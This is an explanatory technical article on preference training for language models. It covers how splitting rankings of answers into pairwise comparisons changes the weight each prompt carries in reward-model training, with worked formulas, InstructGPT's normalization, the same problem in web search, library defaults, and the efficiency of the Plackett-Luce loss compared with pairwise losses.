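# How turning rankings into pairwise comparisons reweights prompts and values

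## How ranked answers are used to train language models

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question is often a poor answer to it. Developers therefore add a later stage called preference training. People, called *annotators*, compare several answers to the same request, called the *prompt*, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers they preferred more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT. A second AI model often serves as the annotator instead.

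Comparison suits this purpose because it demands relatively little of people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. In early experiments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when scoring answers on an absolute scale (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*).

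### From a ranking to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure that much later work builds on. To build OpenAI's InstructGPT, the researchers started with a language model already trained on answers written by people. They sampled K answers to each prompt by running the model K times. The answers differed because the model picks its words partly at random. An annotator then ranked them from best to worst.

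Developers then use the rankings to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a numerical score for that answer. They usually build it from a language model, adding a small final layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. They adjust the model until its scores match the annotators' rankings as closely as possible.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, since the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data. InstructGPT's last step used about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the scores depended on what the reward model had learned from about 33,000 training prompts with ranked answers. A bias in the reward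 model can therefore carry over to prompts whose answers no annotator ranked.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Training a reward model on comparisons requires some rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

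P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)) = σ(a − b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. The model therefore allows for annotators who sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer. It doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, because adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities.

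For one pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

The loss is about 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by one point, 0.69 when the scores are level and 1.31 when the preferred answer trails by one. Training lowers the average loss over the pairs in the dataset, so the pairs in which the preferred answer trails by the most have the largest effect on the network.

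*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, that does not need a separate reward model. DPO defines an answer's score as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the language model in training to its probability under a frozen reference copy. It uses these scores in the pairwise loss above to train the language model directly, without a reinforcement learning step.

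### The Plackett-Luce model

The Bradley-Terry model compares two answers at a time. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to a whole ranking by treating the ranking as a series of choices, first the best answer in the full list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. According to the documentation of PlackettLuce, a software package for fitting such models, the idea comes from R. Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available. Plackett derived the same model in 1975, which is why it has both names.

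Suppose an annotator ranks four answers A over B over C over D, and their scores are a, b, c and d. The probability of that ranking is

P(A over B over C over D) = [e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d)] × [e^b / (e^b + e^c + e^d)] × [e^c / (e^c + e^d)]

The first factor is the probability of choosing A from all four answers, the second is the probability of choosing B from the remaining three, and the third is the probability of choosing C over D. Only D is then left, so there is no fourth factor. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the factors are about 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, and their product is about 0.31. If all four scores were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of 1/24, or about 0.04.

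With two answers, only the first choice remains, and the formula becomes e^a / (e^a + e^b), which is again the Bradley-Terry probability. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) uses Plackett-Luce to model an annotator who ranks K answers to one prompt, with ordinary pairwise training as the case K = 2. Ziegler and colleagues used an intermediate case in which annotators picked only the best of four answers, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the first factor above.

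### Counting the pairs in a ranking

Anyone who has a ranking but wants to use the pairwise loss can split the ranking up. This is *rank breaking*. Full rank breaking keeps every pair, and for A over B over C over D it gives six:

- A over B
- A over C
- A over D
- B over C
- B over D
- C over D

The top answer wins three comparisons, the second wins two and the third wins one. In general the count is (K − 1) + (K − 2) + … + 1, which equals K(K − 1)/2. It grows roughly with the square of K:

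| Answers ranked (K) | Pairs, K(K − 1)/2 | Answers to read, one ranking | Answers to read, every pair shown separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 21 | 7 | 42 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 72 |

These counts assume that the annotator never declares a tie, but instructions sometimes allow ties. Ouyang and colleagues, in their guidelines for final evaluations, told annotators to mark answers as tied when they could not tell which was more likely to harm a user. A tied pair has no winner, so the simple pairwise loss cannot use it and the number of usable pairs falls.

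Full rank breaking is only one option. Tang and Feng (2025) note in *Beyond Pairwise* that many academic studies have a reward model score several answers and keep only the highest and the lowest, so every prompt supplies exactly one pair, however many answers it had. Other researchers train on the whole ranking, using Plackett-Luce or a related model.

### Why collect rankings at all

Annotators are asked to rank several answers at once mainly because reading takes so long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators choosing between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question about a source document. One choice took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, and produced a single pair. Most of the effort goes into understanding the question and the answers, and an annotator who already has both in mind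 can place a third answer without starting again. Ziegler and colleagues showed four answers at once for this reason, so that annotators read the prompt once for all four. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine to collect comparisons faster.

The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which an annotator sees each pair separately and remembers nothing from earlier pairs. Nobody would work quite like that, but the gap is large enough that the point would hold even if annotators remembered a good deal.

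Ranking reduces the number of judgments people have to make as well as the amount they have to read. *Best-worst scaling*, an older survey method, asks people only for the best and worst of four items. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) explains that those two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving open only the order of the middle two. The savings grow with longer lists. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), a study of medical images, one annotator sorted 50 images with 206 comparisons and another with 211, while comparing every pair would have taken 1,225. The sorting procedure therefore inferred the order of roughly a thousand pairs that each annotator had never directly compared. An expert spent longer on each comparison when sorting (3.17 seconds against 1.23) but still finished in under half the time,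 and agreement between annotators did not suffer.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) observes that people may struggle to produce a full ranking when the differences between candidates are subtle, and gives this as one reason pairwise judgments remain popular. Lambert describes a choice between two answers, often with a scale for how strong the preference is, as the most common way to collect human preferences. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) finds that current methods work mostly on pairs, even though one ranking carries more information per annotation.

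The balance may shift as AI models do more of the judging. Katkuri and colleagues, who train simulated robot arms, have a vision-language model rank three, four or five camera images in one query, and fatigue is not a concern with such a model. Haldar and colleagues also build their rankings without people. Five language models each answer a prompt, and a reward model scores the answers to rank them.

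### What one ranking contains

A ranking puts answers in a single order, so it can't contain a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even if the annotator's preferences do. Pairs collected separately can contain cycles, whether they come from one annotator or several, and the PlackettLuce documentation includes a toy dataset with one. Four answers form six pairs, and judging each pair separately can produce 2^6 = 64 different sets of verdicts. Only 24 of these match an ordering of the four answers, and the other 40 all contain a cycle.

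The six pairs from a ranking of four answers carry less information than six separate judgments. Once A is ranked over B, B over C and C over D, the other three pairs follow. In a ranking of nine answers, the eight pairs of neighbours determine all 36 pairs. As a rough measure, four answers have 24 possible orders, so a ranking of them conveys at most 4.6 bits, the equivalent of 4.6 yes-or-no answers, while six separate judgments can convey 6 bits. A ranking of nine answers conveys at most 18.5 bits, while 36 separate judgments can convey 36.

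One person's judgments within a single list may also not be independent. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that, under the Plackett-Luce model, a single query on a list containing several copies of the same two items would return several independent comparisons between them. The paper concedes that this may be an artifact of the model, because a human evaluator is unlikely to judge each copy afresh. Haldar and colleagues object on statistical grounds to rank breaking, which they call the naive approach. They argue that it is inherently less efficient than modeling the ranking as a whole, because it discards the structure of the original ranking.

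Models can still be trained on the pairs, and the pairwise loss is simple and well tested. But a dataset often mixes rankings of different lengths, so whoever trains the model has to choose, deliberately or by default, how much each ranking influences it. A ranking of nine answers supplies 36 pairs and a ranking of four supplies 6, even though each is one annotator's response to one prompt.

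## How the number of pairs sets the weight of a prompt

Suppose a developer collects rankings for 2,000 prompts. Annotators rank four answers for 1,000 of the prompts and nine answers for the other 1,000. Full rank breaking turns the first group into 6,000 pairs and the second into 36,000. If the developer puts all 42,000 pairs into one training set and counts each pair equally, the nine-answer prompts supply 86% of the terms in the loss, although they are only half of the prompts. The name for such a training set is *pooled pairs*, and its loss is

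pooled loss = (sum of all pair losses) / (total number of pairs)

A prompt's weight in this loss is proportional to its number of pairs, K(K − 1)/2. *Per-prompt averaging* takes the average within each prompt first and then the average of those results:

per-prompt loss = average over prompts of [(sum of the prompt's pair losses) / (the prompt's number of pairs)]

Every prompt now has a weight of one, and each half of the dataset supplies 50% of the total weight. But pairs no longer count equally. A pair from a nine-answer ranking has a weight of 1/36, and one from a four-answer ranking has a weight of 1/6.

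Real datasets can contain more than two values of K. If equal numbers of prompts had each value from four to nine, the shares would be as follows:

| Answers ranked (K) | Pairs per prompt | Share of the pooled loss | Share with per-prompt averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5% | 17% |
| 5 | 10 | 9% | 17% |
| 6 | 15 | 13% | 17% |
| 7 | 21 | 18% | 17% |
| 8 | 28 | 24% | 17% |
| 9 | 36 | 31% | 17% |

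The two losses differ only when the number of pairs varies between prompts, so they are identical if K is the same for every prompt and there are no ties.

Developers face the same choice when they test a reward model. Suppose the model picks the annotator's preferred answer in 60% of the pairs from four-answer prompts and 75% of the pairs from nine-answer prompts. If the test set has equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the model's accuracy is 73% when all pairs are pooled and 67.5% when each prompt counts once. A developer who pools the test pairs as well as the training pairs would have trouble noticing that the model does worse on the shorter rankings.

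Neither weighting is correct in every case. Pooling counts the 36 pairs from a nine-answer prompt as if they were independent judgments, but they all come from a single ranking. Per-prompt averaging gives that ranking the same weight as a ranking of four answers, even though it contains more information. Dividing by K − 1 instead of by the number of pairs would be a compromise, giving a nine-answer prompt 2.25 times the weight of a four-answer prompt, instead of six times the weight or the same weight.

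### What InstructGPT did

Ouyang and colleagues faced this problem when they trained InstructGPT's reward model in 2022. They used 33,207 training prompts, of which annotators had written 6,623 and customers had submitted 26,584. Annotators ranked K responses to each prompt, with K between four and nine. Leaving ties aside, the rankings must have contained between about 199,000 pairs (if every K were four) and 1.2 million (if every K were nine).

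When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, fitting its training data too closely and doing worse on new comparisons. They note that the comparisons within one ranking are strongly correlated, and they attribute the overfitting to repetition. An answer in a ranking of K appears in K − 1 pairs. Shuffling scatters these pairs through the training run, so the answer can contribute to K − 1 separate updates of the network. An answer in a ranking of four can contribute to three updates, and one in a ranking of nine can contribute to eight.

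Other results in the paper support this explanation. Changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by up to 50% made little difference to the reward model, but more than one pass through the data quickly led to overfitting. One pass through shuffled pairs already shows the network the same answers several times, so it is not surprising that this also leads to overfitting.

The researchers solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as a single element of a training batch, the group of examples used for one update. The network scores each of the K answers once, and the program computes every pair's loss from those K scores. This also saves computation, because scoring nine answers takes nine runs of the network, whereas scoring the 36 pairs one at a time would take 72. Each batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 pairs, and one pass through the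 33,207 prompts took about 519 batches. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model no longer overfitted and that its accuracy on held-out comparisons was much better.

They print the loss with a factor that divides by the number of pairs:

loss = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × E[log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)]

Here E is the expected value over the comparisons in the dataset. InstructGPT therefore corrected for the unequal weight of long and short rankings. Pooling pairs can cause this skew, but developers who collect rankings of different lengths can avoid it.

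The formula is a kind of shorthand, though. It contains a single K, as if every prompt had the same number of answers, and the factor stands outside the average. Read literally, it divides the whole loss by a constant, which leaves the relative weights of the prompts unchanged. It would hardly affect training at all, because Adam, the optimization algorithm that the researchers used, scales its steps according to the size of recent gradients and so largely cancels any constant factor. The correction works only if the program uses each prompt's own K and divides before averaging over prompts:

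loss = average over prompts of [−1 / (K_i(K_i − 1)/2) × sum over the pairs of prompt i of log σ(score difference)]

This is the natural reading for a system that treats each prompt as one batch element. Lambert reads the loss the same way, explaining that without the reweighting, prompts with more answers would contribute more to the total simply because they generate more pairs.

### Grouping pairs and dividing by their number

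InstructGPT's procedure combines two changes that solve different problems. Grouping a prompt's pairs into one batch element prevents repeated updates on the same answers and saves computation. Dividing by the number of pairs gives prompts equal weight. A developer can make either change without the other:

| | Not divided by the number of pairs | Divided by the number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs shuffled** | Unequal weights, repeated updates | Equal weights, repeated updates |
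| **Pairs grouped by prompt** | Unequal weights, one update per pass | Equal weights, one update per pass |

In the top right cell, each pair from a nine-answer ranking has 1/36 of a prompt's weight, but the network still processes each answer in up to eight different updates. In the bottom left cell, the network processes each answer once per pass, but a nine-answer prompt has six times the weight of a four-answer prompt in that update.

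Grouping a prompt's pairs in one batch is easily confused with dividing their loss by the number of pairs. Lambert presents the reweighting as the answer to overfitting, and adds that averaging a prompt's pairs within one batch reduces overfitting to individual prompts and stops prompts with many answers from dominating the loss. Ouyang and colleagues credit the grouping with ending the overfitting, and they don't explain in their account of reward-model training why they divide by the number of pairs.

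InstructGPT also compares only two arrangements, shuffled pairs and the final method. If the final method used the loss as printed, it differs from shuffled pairs in both grouping and weights, which are the top left and bottom right cells of the table. The finding about repeated passes makes it likely that grouping accounts for most of the improvement, but the shuffled model may have overfitted partly because the nine-answer prompts had so much weight. Training the two missing versions would show how much each change contributed, but the paper doesn't describe such a test. InstructGPT is therefore good evidence that shuffled pairs can cause overfitting, but little evidence of how much harm the unequal weights do by themselves.

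### How a batch average brings the imbalance back

Whether prompts get equal weight depends on how the program averages the losses in a batch, even when the pairs are grouped by prompt. A common method is to take the mean over all the pairs in the batch, which gives more weight to prompts with more pairs.

Take a batch with one four-answer prompt, whose six pairs have an average loss of 0.9, and one nine-answer prompt, whose 36 pairs have an average loss of 0.3. The mean over all 42 pairs is

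(6 × 0.9 + 36 × 0.3) / 42 = 0.39

The average of the two prompts' averages is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60. The first calculation gives the nine-answer prompt 86% of the weight, as in the pooled dataset, even though the program kept each prompt's pairs together. It also overstates how well the model does on the average prompt.

With a mean over pairs, a prompt's weight also depends on which other prompts are in the batch. In a batch of 64 four-answer prompts, each has 1/64 of the weight, or about 1.6%. If the other 63 prompts have nine answers each, the four-answer prompt supplies 6 of 2,274 pairs, and its weight falls to about 0.26%. Random batches mix short and long rankings, so over a whole training run the result is close to pooling. A developer who sorted the prompts by K, perhaps to make better use of memory, would give them nearly equal weights without intending to.

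Splitting a batch between several processors can have a similar effect. If each processor averages the pairs from one prompt, and the program then averages over processors, the result is per-prompt averaging. If each processor instead averages over all the pairs from eight prompts whose rankings differ in length, the longer rankings dominate again. The same program can therefore weight prompts differently on different hardware, so readers can't tell which weighting was used from a description that says only that the loss "averages over comparisons".

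### Ties and the choice of divisor

A ranking of K answers can produce up to K(K − 1)/2 pairs, but ties reduce the number used for training. Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs. Their ranking interface encouraged annotators to declare a tie when two answers seemed similar in quality, so ties were probably not rare.

A developer who wants to normalize then has two possible divisors, the number of possible pairs and the number of surviving pairs:

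| Ranking | Possible pairs | Surviving pairs | Prompt's weight, dividing by possible pairs | Prompt's weight, dividing by surviving pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 answers, no ties | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 answers, two tied | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 9 answers in three tied groups of three | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 9 answers, one winner and eight tied | 36 | 8 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 9 answers, all tied | 36 | 0 | 0 | None, no pairs remain |

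Only dividing by the number of surviving pairs gives every usable prompt a total weight of one, which is the purpose of per-prompt averaging. The disadvantage is that each pair has a large weight when few survive. In the ranking with one winner and eight tied answers, each surviving pair has a weight of 1/8 instead of 1/36, and all eight pairs include the winner. If the annotator misjudged the winner, the error affects the prompt's entire weight. The program must also skip prompts whose answers are all tied, to avoid dividing by zero.

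Dividing by possible pairs gives less weight to prompts on which the annotator saw little difference between the answers. One can defend this because such a ranking contains fewer verdicts. But prompts with several equally good or equally bad answers then have less influence on the reward model, which a developer may not have intended. Ouyang and colleagues divide by the number of possible pairs in their printed formula, while their description of the batches mentions only the upper limit of 2,304 comparisons and the dropping of ties. Neither the formula nor the description establishes which divisor the program used.

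Ties also reduce a prompt's weight when pairs are pooled. A nine-answer ranking with one winner and eight tied answers supplies eight pairs, barely more than the six from a four-answer ranking without ties. The number of answers, K, is therefore only a rough guide to a prompt's weight, and someone checking a dataset for skew should count the pairs it contains.

### The same problem in web search

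Search engine researchers encountered this problem more than fifteen years before InstructGPT. A search engine ranks documents by how well they match a query, and researchers can train it on pairs of documents in which people have judged one more relevant than the other. The query corresponds to the prompt and the documents to the answers.

Ranking SVM, which was a widely used method of this kind, learns a scoring function by classifying pairs as correctly or incorrectly ordered. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Adapting Ranking SVM to Document Retrieval* that it combined the pairs from all queries and treated them alike, which biased the result towards queries with many relevant documents. To illustrate this, they trained a separate model on each of two queries from OHSUMED, a collection of medical references, and a third model on both queries together. The third model was close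 to the model for the query with more pairs.

Their solution was to give every pair from a query the weight

weight of a pair = (largest number of pairs for any query) / (number of pairs for this query)

If the largest query has 10,000 pairs, each of its pairs has a weight of 1. Each pair from a query with 1,000 pairs has a weight of 10, so both queries have a total weight of 10,000. Per-prompt averaging produces the same relative weights by lowering the weight of large queries instead of raising the weight of small ones.

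Unlike Ouyang and colleagues, they tested the weighting separately. Their full method also penalized mistakes near the top of the results more heavily, so they trained versions with only one of the two changes. On OHSUMED, which has 106 queries, the number of pairs per query ranged from under 1,000 to over 10,000. Query weighting alone improved on ordinary Ranking SVM there, and the full method did better still. On 2,198 queries from a commercial search engine, query weighting alone brought little improvement.

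Cao and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the commercial queries had fewer than 100 pairs, so the imbalance was not severe. This is plausible but incomplete, because relative weights depend on ratios. A query with 90 pairs has nine times the weight of one with 10, a larger ratio than between the longest and shortest rankings in InstructGPT. An imbalance may also do little harm when queries with many pairs and queries with few need much the same scoring function. The two datasets differed in other ways too, such as the number of features (7 for OHSUMED and 426 for the commercial data), so we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

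Liu's (2009) survey explains why pairs make the problem worse than single documents do. The number of pairs can grow with the square of the number of documents. It can also vary widely between queries with equally long lists, because only documents with different relevance labels form a pair. Suppose two queries have 100 documents each, all labeled either relevant or irrelevant. If one document is relevant, the query supplies 1 × 99 = 99 pairs. If 50 are relevant, it supplies 50 × 50 = 2,500, which gives it about 25 times the weight. This is the search version of the problem with ties, and the normalized loss in the survey divides by the number of pairs each query actually has.

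The survey also gives a reason to prefer equal weights. Search researchers evaluate a system on each query separately and then average over queries, so a loss dominated by a few queries with many pairs does not match how they judge the system. Dividing each query's loss by its number of pairs brings the loss closer to that measure. A similar argument applies to language models when developers evaluate them prompt by prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues did when they measured how often annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers on held-out prompts. The argument would be weaker if annotators ranked more answers for certain prompts because those prompts mattered more.

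Liu reports that normalization led to a significant improvement, citing Cao and colleagues and later work. Cao and colleagues' results were more mixed, since query weighting alone hardly helped on one of the two datasets. Their experiments also used linear scoring functions with at most a few hundred features. They show that unequal pair counts can change what a ranking model learns, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a large neural network.

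Other search researchers, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), argued in *Learning to Rank* that training on pairs ignores that the task is to order a list. They proposed using whole lists as training examples instead. Each query is then one training example, although the size of its loss may still depend on the length of its list.

### What training libraries do by default

Most developers who train on preferences today use an open library instead of writing their own loss, and the library's data format has a large influence on the weight of each prompt. In Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, an example for DPO consists of one prompt, one chosen answer and one rejected answer. In the sample given, the prompt is a question about the colour of the sky, the chosen answer is "It is blue" and the rejected answer is "It is green". Reward models in the library are also trained on examples with one chosen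 and one rejected answer, using the Bradley-Terry pairwise loss.

Other libraries use the same layout. EasyDeL takes a dataset with one column of chosen texts and one of rejected texts. TorchRL, the PyTorch project's reinforcement learning library, also reads one chosen and one rejected text from each row of its comparison data.

This format works well for data collected as pairs. A developer who has rankings must convert them first, and full rank breaking turns a nine-answer ranking into 36 rows. Only the repeated prompt shows that those rows are related. If the training program shuffles the rows and averages their losses, as training programs normally do, the result is pooled pairs, the arrangement that led to overfitting in InstructGPT. The libraries weight all rows equally, so whoever prepares the dataset sets each prompt's weight by deciding how many rows it has.

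Cleaning steps can also change the number of pairs. The TorchRL code drops a pair if the two texts are identical or if either falls below a minimum word count. In its example of a pair to remove, the chosen text is "Yes" and the rejected text is "No". The filter makes sense for summaries, which the code was written to handle. In a mixed dataset, it could remove most of the pairs for questions that call for a very short answer, and those prompts would lose weight or disappear from training.

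Many published datasets avoid the imbalance by keeping only one pair per prompt, as in the studies that Tang and Feng describe. Lambert says the most common practice is to reduce ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer. Keeping one pair per prompt gives all prompts equal weight in an ordinary pairwise library, but it discards most of the ranking. For a ranking of nine answers, 35 of the 36 pairs go unused.

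Lambert also writes that developers typically put all of a prompt's comparisons in the same batch and average them. InstructGPT's method and programs modelled on it work this way, but when a dataset stores comparisons as separate chosen and rejected rows, the developer has to add the grouping.

There are simpler ways to equalize the weights. One is to multiply each row's loss by a stored weight, equal to one divided by the number of surviving pairs for its prompt. The program must not then undo this correction when it averages over a batch. Another is to draw one pair at random from each prompt on every pass through the data. Averaged over many draws, this gives the same loss as per-prompt averaging, and no answer appears more than once in a pass. However, a single pass uses only a small part of each ranking, and further passes bring back the risk of overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues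 observed. Repeating the rows of short rankings until every prompt has the same number would also equalize the weights, but it is a poor choice because the repetition also risks overfitting. A four-answer prompt would need six copies of each of its pairs to match a nine-answer prompt.

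## The Plackett-Luce loss compared with a sum of pairwise losses

Splitting a ranking into pairs is one of two standard ways to train a reward model on it. The other, described in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to keep the ranking whole and use the Plackett-Luce model. For a ranking of four answers, the pairwise loss is a sum of six terms, one for each pair, while the Plackett-Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole ranking.

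If the four scores are equal, the pairwise sum is 6 × log 2 = 4.16, which corresponds to a probability of 1/64. The Plackett-Luce loss is log 24 = 3.18, which corresponds to 1/24. The pairwise sum is larger because it treats the ranking as six independent comparisons, and so assigns some probability to cycles, which no ranking can produce.

Comparing the two losses helps in choosing how to weight each ranking. Pooling counts a ranking of nine answers as six times as much evidence as a ranking of four, while per-prompt averaging counts them equally. The Plackett-Luce model lets us calculate how much evidence each ranking contains, if the model's assumptions hold.

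### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent

Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give an equivalent description of the Plackett-Luce model, in which the annotator perceives each answer's quality as its true score plus a random error, then sorts the answers by perceived quality. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The annotator makes only one error per answer, and it affects every comparison that includes that answer. Someone who overrates A when ranking nine answers overrates it in all eight of its pairs.

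For example, three equally good answers A, B and C have six possible orders, all equally likely. A beats B in three of them (ABC, ACB and CAB), and A also beats C in two of those three. If A beat B, the chance that A also beat C is therefore 2/3, rather than the 1/2 it would be if the two results were independent. The correlation between them is 1/3. Pairs with no answer in common, such as A against B and C against D, are independent under the model.

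These correlations add up in longer rankings. Suppose an annotator judged all 36 pairs of nine equally good answers separately, like 36 coin tosses. Each answer would win an average of four of its eight comparisons, with a variance of 8 × 1/4 = 2. In a ranking, each answer is equally likely to finish in any place, so it is equally likely to have any number of wins from zero to eight, with a variance of 6.67. For K answers, the variance is (K − 1)/4 with separate judgments and (K² − 1)/12 in a ranking, which is (K + 1)/3 times as large.

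### How much precision the pairwise loss gives up

In one simple case, we can calculate exactly how much this dependence reduces accuracy. Suppose that a large number of annotators, n, independently rank the same K answers, that the Plackett-Luce model holds, and that all K answers have the same true score. A developer's estimates of the scores from these rankings vary around the true values because the rankings are random, and a better method gives estimates with a smaller variance.

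Only differences between scores matter, so the calculation uses *contrasts*, which are weighted sums of the scores with weights that add up to zero. The squared weights add up to one, as in (a − b)/√2, so that all contrasts are on the same scale. The variances below are for a single ranking. Dividing them by n gives the variances for n rankings, and doubling the variance of (a − b)/√2 gives the variance of a − b.

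For the pairwise loss with full rank breaking, the steps are:

1. Take the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to one answer's score. At equal scores, every comparison the answer wins adds 1/2 to the slope and every comparison it loses subtracts 1/2. An answer with w wins has a slope of w − (K − 1)/2.
2. The number of wins is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K − 1, so the slope has a variance of (K² − 1)/12. The K slopes always add up to zero and can vary in only K − 1 directions. This makes the variance per contrast K/(K − 1) times as large, or K(K + 1)/12.
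3. Find the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the scores move away from the best fit. Each pair contributes 1/4 for the difference between its two scores, and all the pairs together give K/4 per contrast.
4. For large n, the variance of the estimate is the variance of the slope divided by the square of the curvature:

[K(K + 1)/12] / (K/4)² = 4(K + 1)/(3K)

The Plackett-Luce loss is simpler, because it is the negative logarithm of the ranking's actual probability under the model. In that case the variance is one divided by the curvature. A choice of the best from m equal answers contributes 1 − 1/m to the total curvature. A ranking of four contains choices from four, three and two answers, which contribute 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92. In general the sum is K − H_K, where H_K is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. By symmetry, the K − 1 contrasts share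 this equally, so

variance = (K − 1)/(K − H_K)

Khetan and Oh prove a lower bound on the error of any unbiased estimator. For complete rankings, their formula reduces to this same factor, so no unbiased method can do better than the Plackett-Luce loss when n is large.

The efficiency of the pairwise loss is the Plackett-Luce variance divided by the pairwise variance:

| Answers ranked (K) | Variance, pairwise loss | Variance, Plackett-Luce loss | Efficiency of the pairwise loss |
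|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 94% |
| 7 | 1.52 | 1.36 | 89% |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 87.5% |
| Very large | 1.33 | 1.00 | 75% |

An efficiency of 87.5% means that the Plackett-Luce loss needs about 875 rankings to match the precision of the pairwise loss with 1,000. This difference is modest, and a developer who already has a working pairwise program may reasonably decide that it isn't worth a rewrite.

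Counting the pairs as independent is a much larger mistake. If they were independent, the variance of the pairwise estimate would be 4/K, and the true variance is (K + 1)/3 times that. For nine answers the factor is 3.33, so the 36 pairs are worth about 36/3.33 = 10.8 independent ones. For four answers it is 1.67, and the six pairs are worth 3.6. The general formula is

equivalent independent pairs = 3K(K − 1) / [2(K + 1)]

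For long rankings this grows roughly in proportion to K, while the number of pairs grows with its square.

The percentages assume equal scores and would change if some answers were clearly better than others. They also assume that many annotators rank the same answers, but with language models a given set of answers usually gets only one ranking. The same efficiencies and pair counts still apply when each ranking covers new answers, as long as the score is a linear function of features that all prompts share, the features of different answers are drawn independently from the same distribution, and the true scores are close together. This setting is closer to how a reward model learns, since a reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others.

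### Proofs and experiments with the two losses

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao compared the two losses for RLHF in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that the Plackett-Luce model holds and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, such as those a pretrained language model computes just before its last layer. They prove that the pairwise and full-ranking estimates both converge to the true parameters as the number of rankings grows, and that the full-ranking estimate has the smaller asymptotic variance. Under these assumptions, InstructGPT's pairwise loss was therefore sound but less efficient than the Plackett-Luce loss.

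The guarantees for a limited number of rankings seem to favour the pairwise loss. The error bound for the full-ranking estimate contains a factor of K², or 81 for nine answers, that the pairwise bound lacks. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao think this factor probably comes from a loose proof rather than a real weakness of the method.

They also ran a simulation. They drew the features and the true parameters at random from a three-dimensional normal distribution, set K to 4 and then to 9, and generated between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimates became more accurate as the number of rankings increased. The full-ranking estimate had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater with nine answers than with four. They plot the errors without reporting percentages, but the greater advantage with nine answers is consistent with the fall in efficiency from 94% to 87.5% in the table above. All the rankings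 in a comparison had the same length, so the simulation doesn't test how to weight long rankings against short ones.

Real datasets mix rankings of different lengths, which Han and Xu (2023) allow for in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model*. They prove that the full-ranking estimate and a pairwise version both converge as the number of items grows, if the comparisons connect the items well enough. They also find that estimates for two items can remain correlated when the items often appear in the same lists, which doesn't happen in large datasets of separate pairs.

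Han and Xu describe the choice of method as a trade-off between precision and computing time. In the older statistical literature, speed was a main reason for breaking rankings into pairs. That reason is much weaker for reward models, because scoring the answers takes far more computation than combining the scores into either loss.

Practical results are less favourable to Plackett-Luce than the theory. According to Katkuri and colleagues, Lee, Yi and Oh found that a rank-breaking method performed better in experiments than the Plackett-Luce loss on the same ranking data. Katkuri and colleagues made a similar comparison with their simulated robot arms. They trained reward models on the vision-language model's rankings of three, four or five images, using either the Plackett-Luce loss or full rank breaking. In two of the three tasks, one or the other had the highest success rate among the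 preference-based methods. The best Plackett-Luce version reached an average final success rate of 86%. In every task, Plackett-Luce was competitive with the other methods or better for at least one of the three ranking lengths, but picking the best of three lengths makes it look better than it is. Other differences between training runs could hide a saving of 6% to 12% in rankings.

### Which pairs recover the true scores

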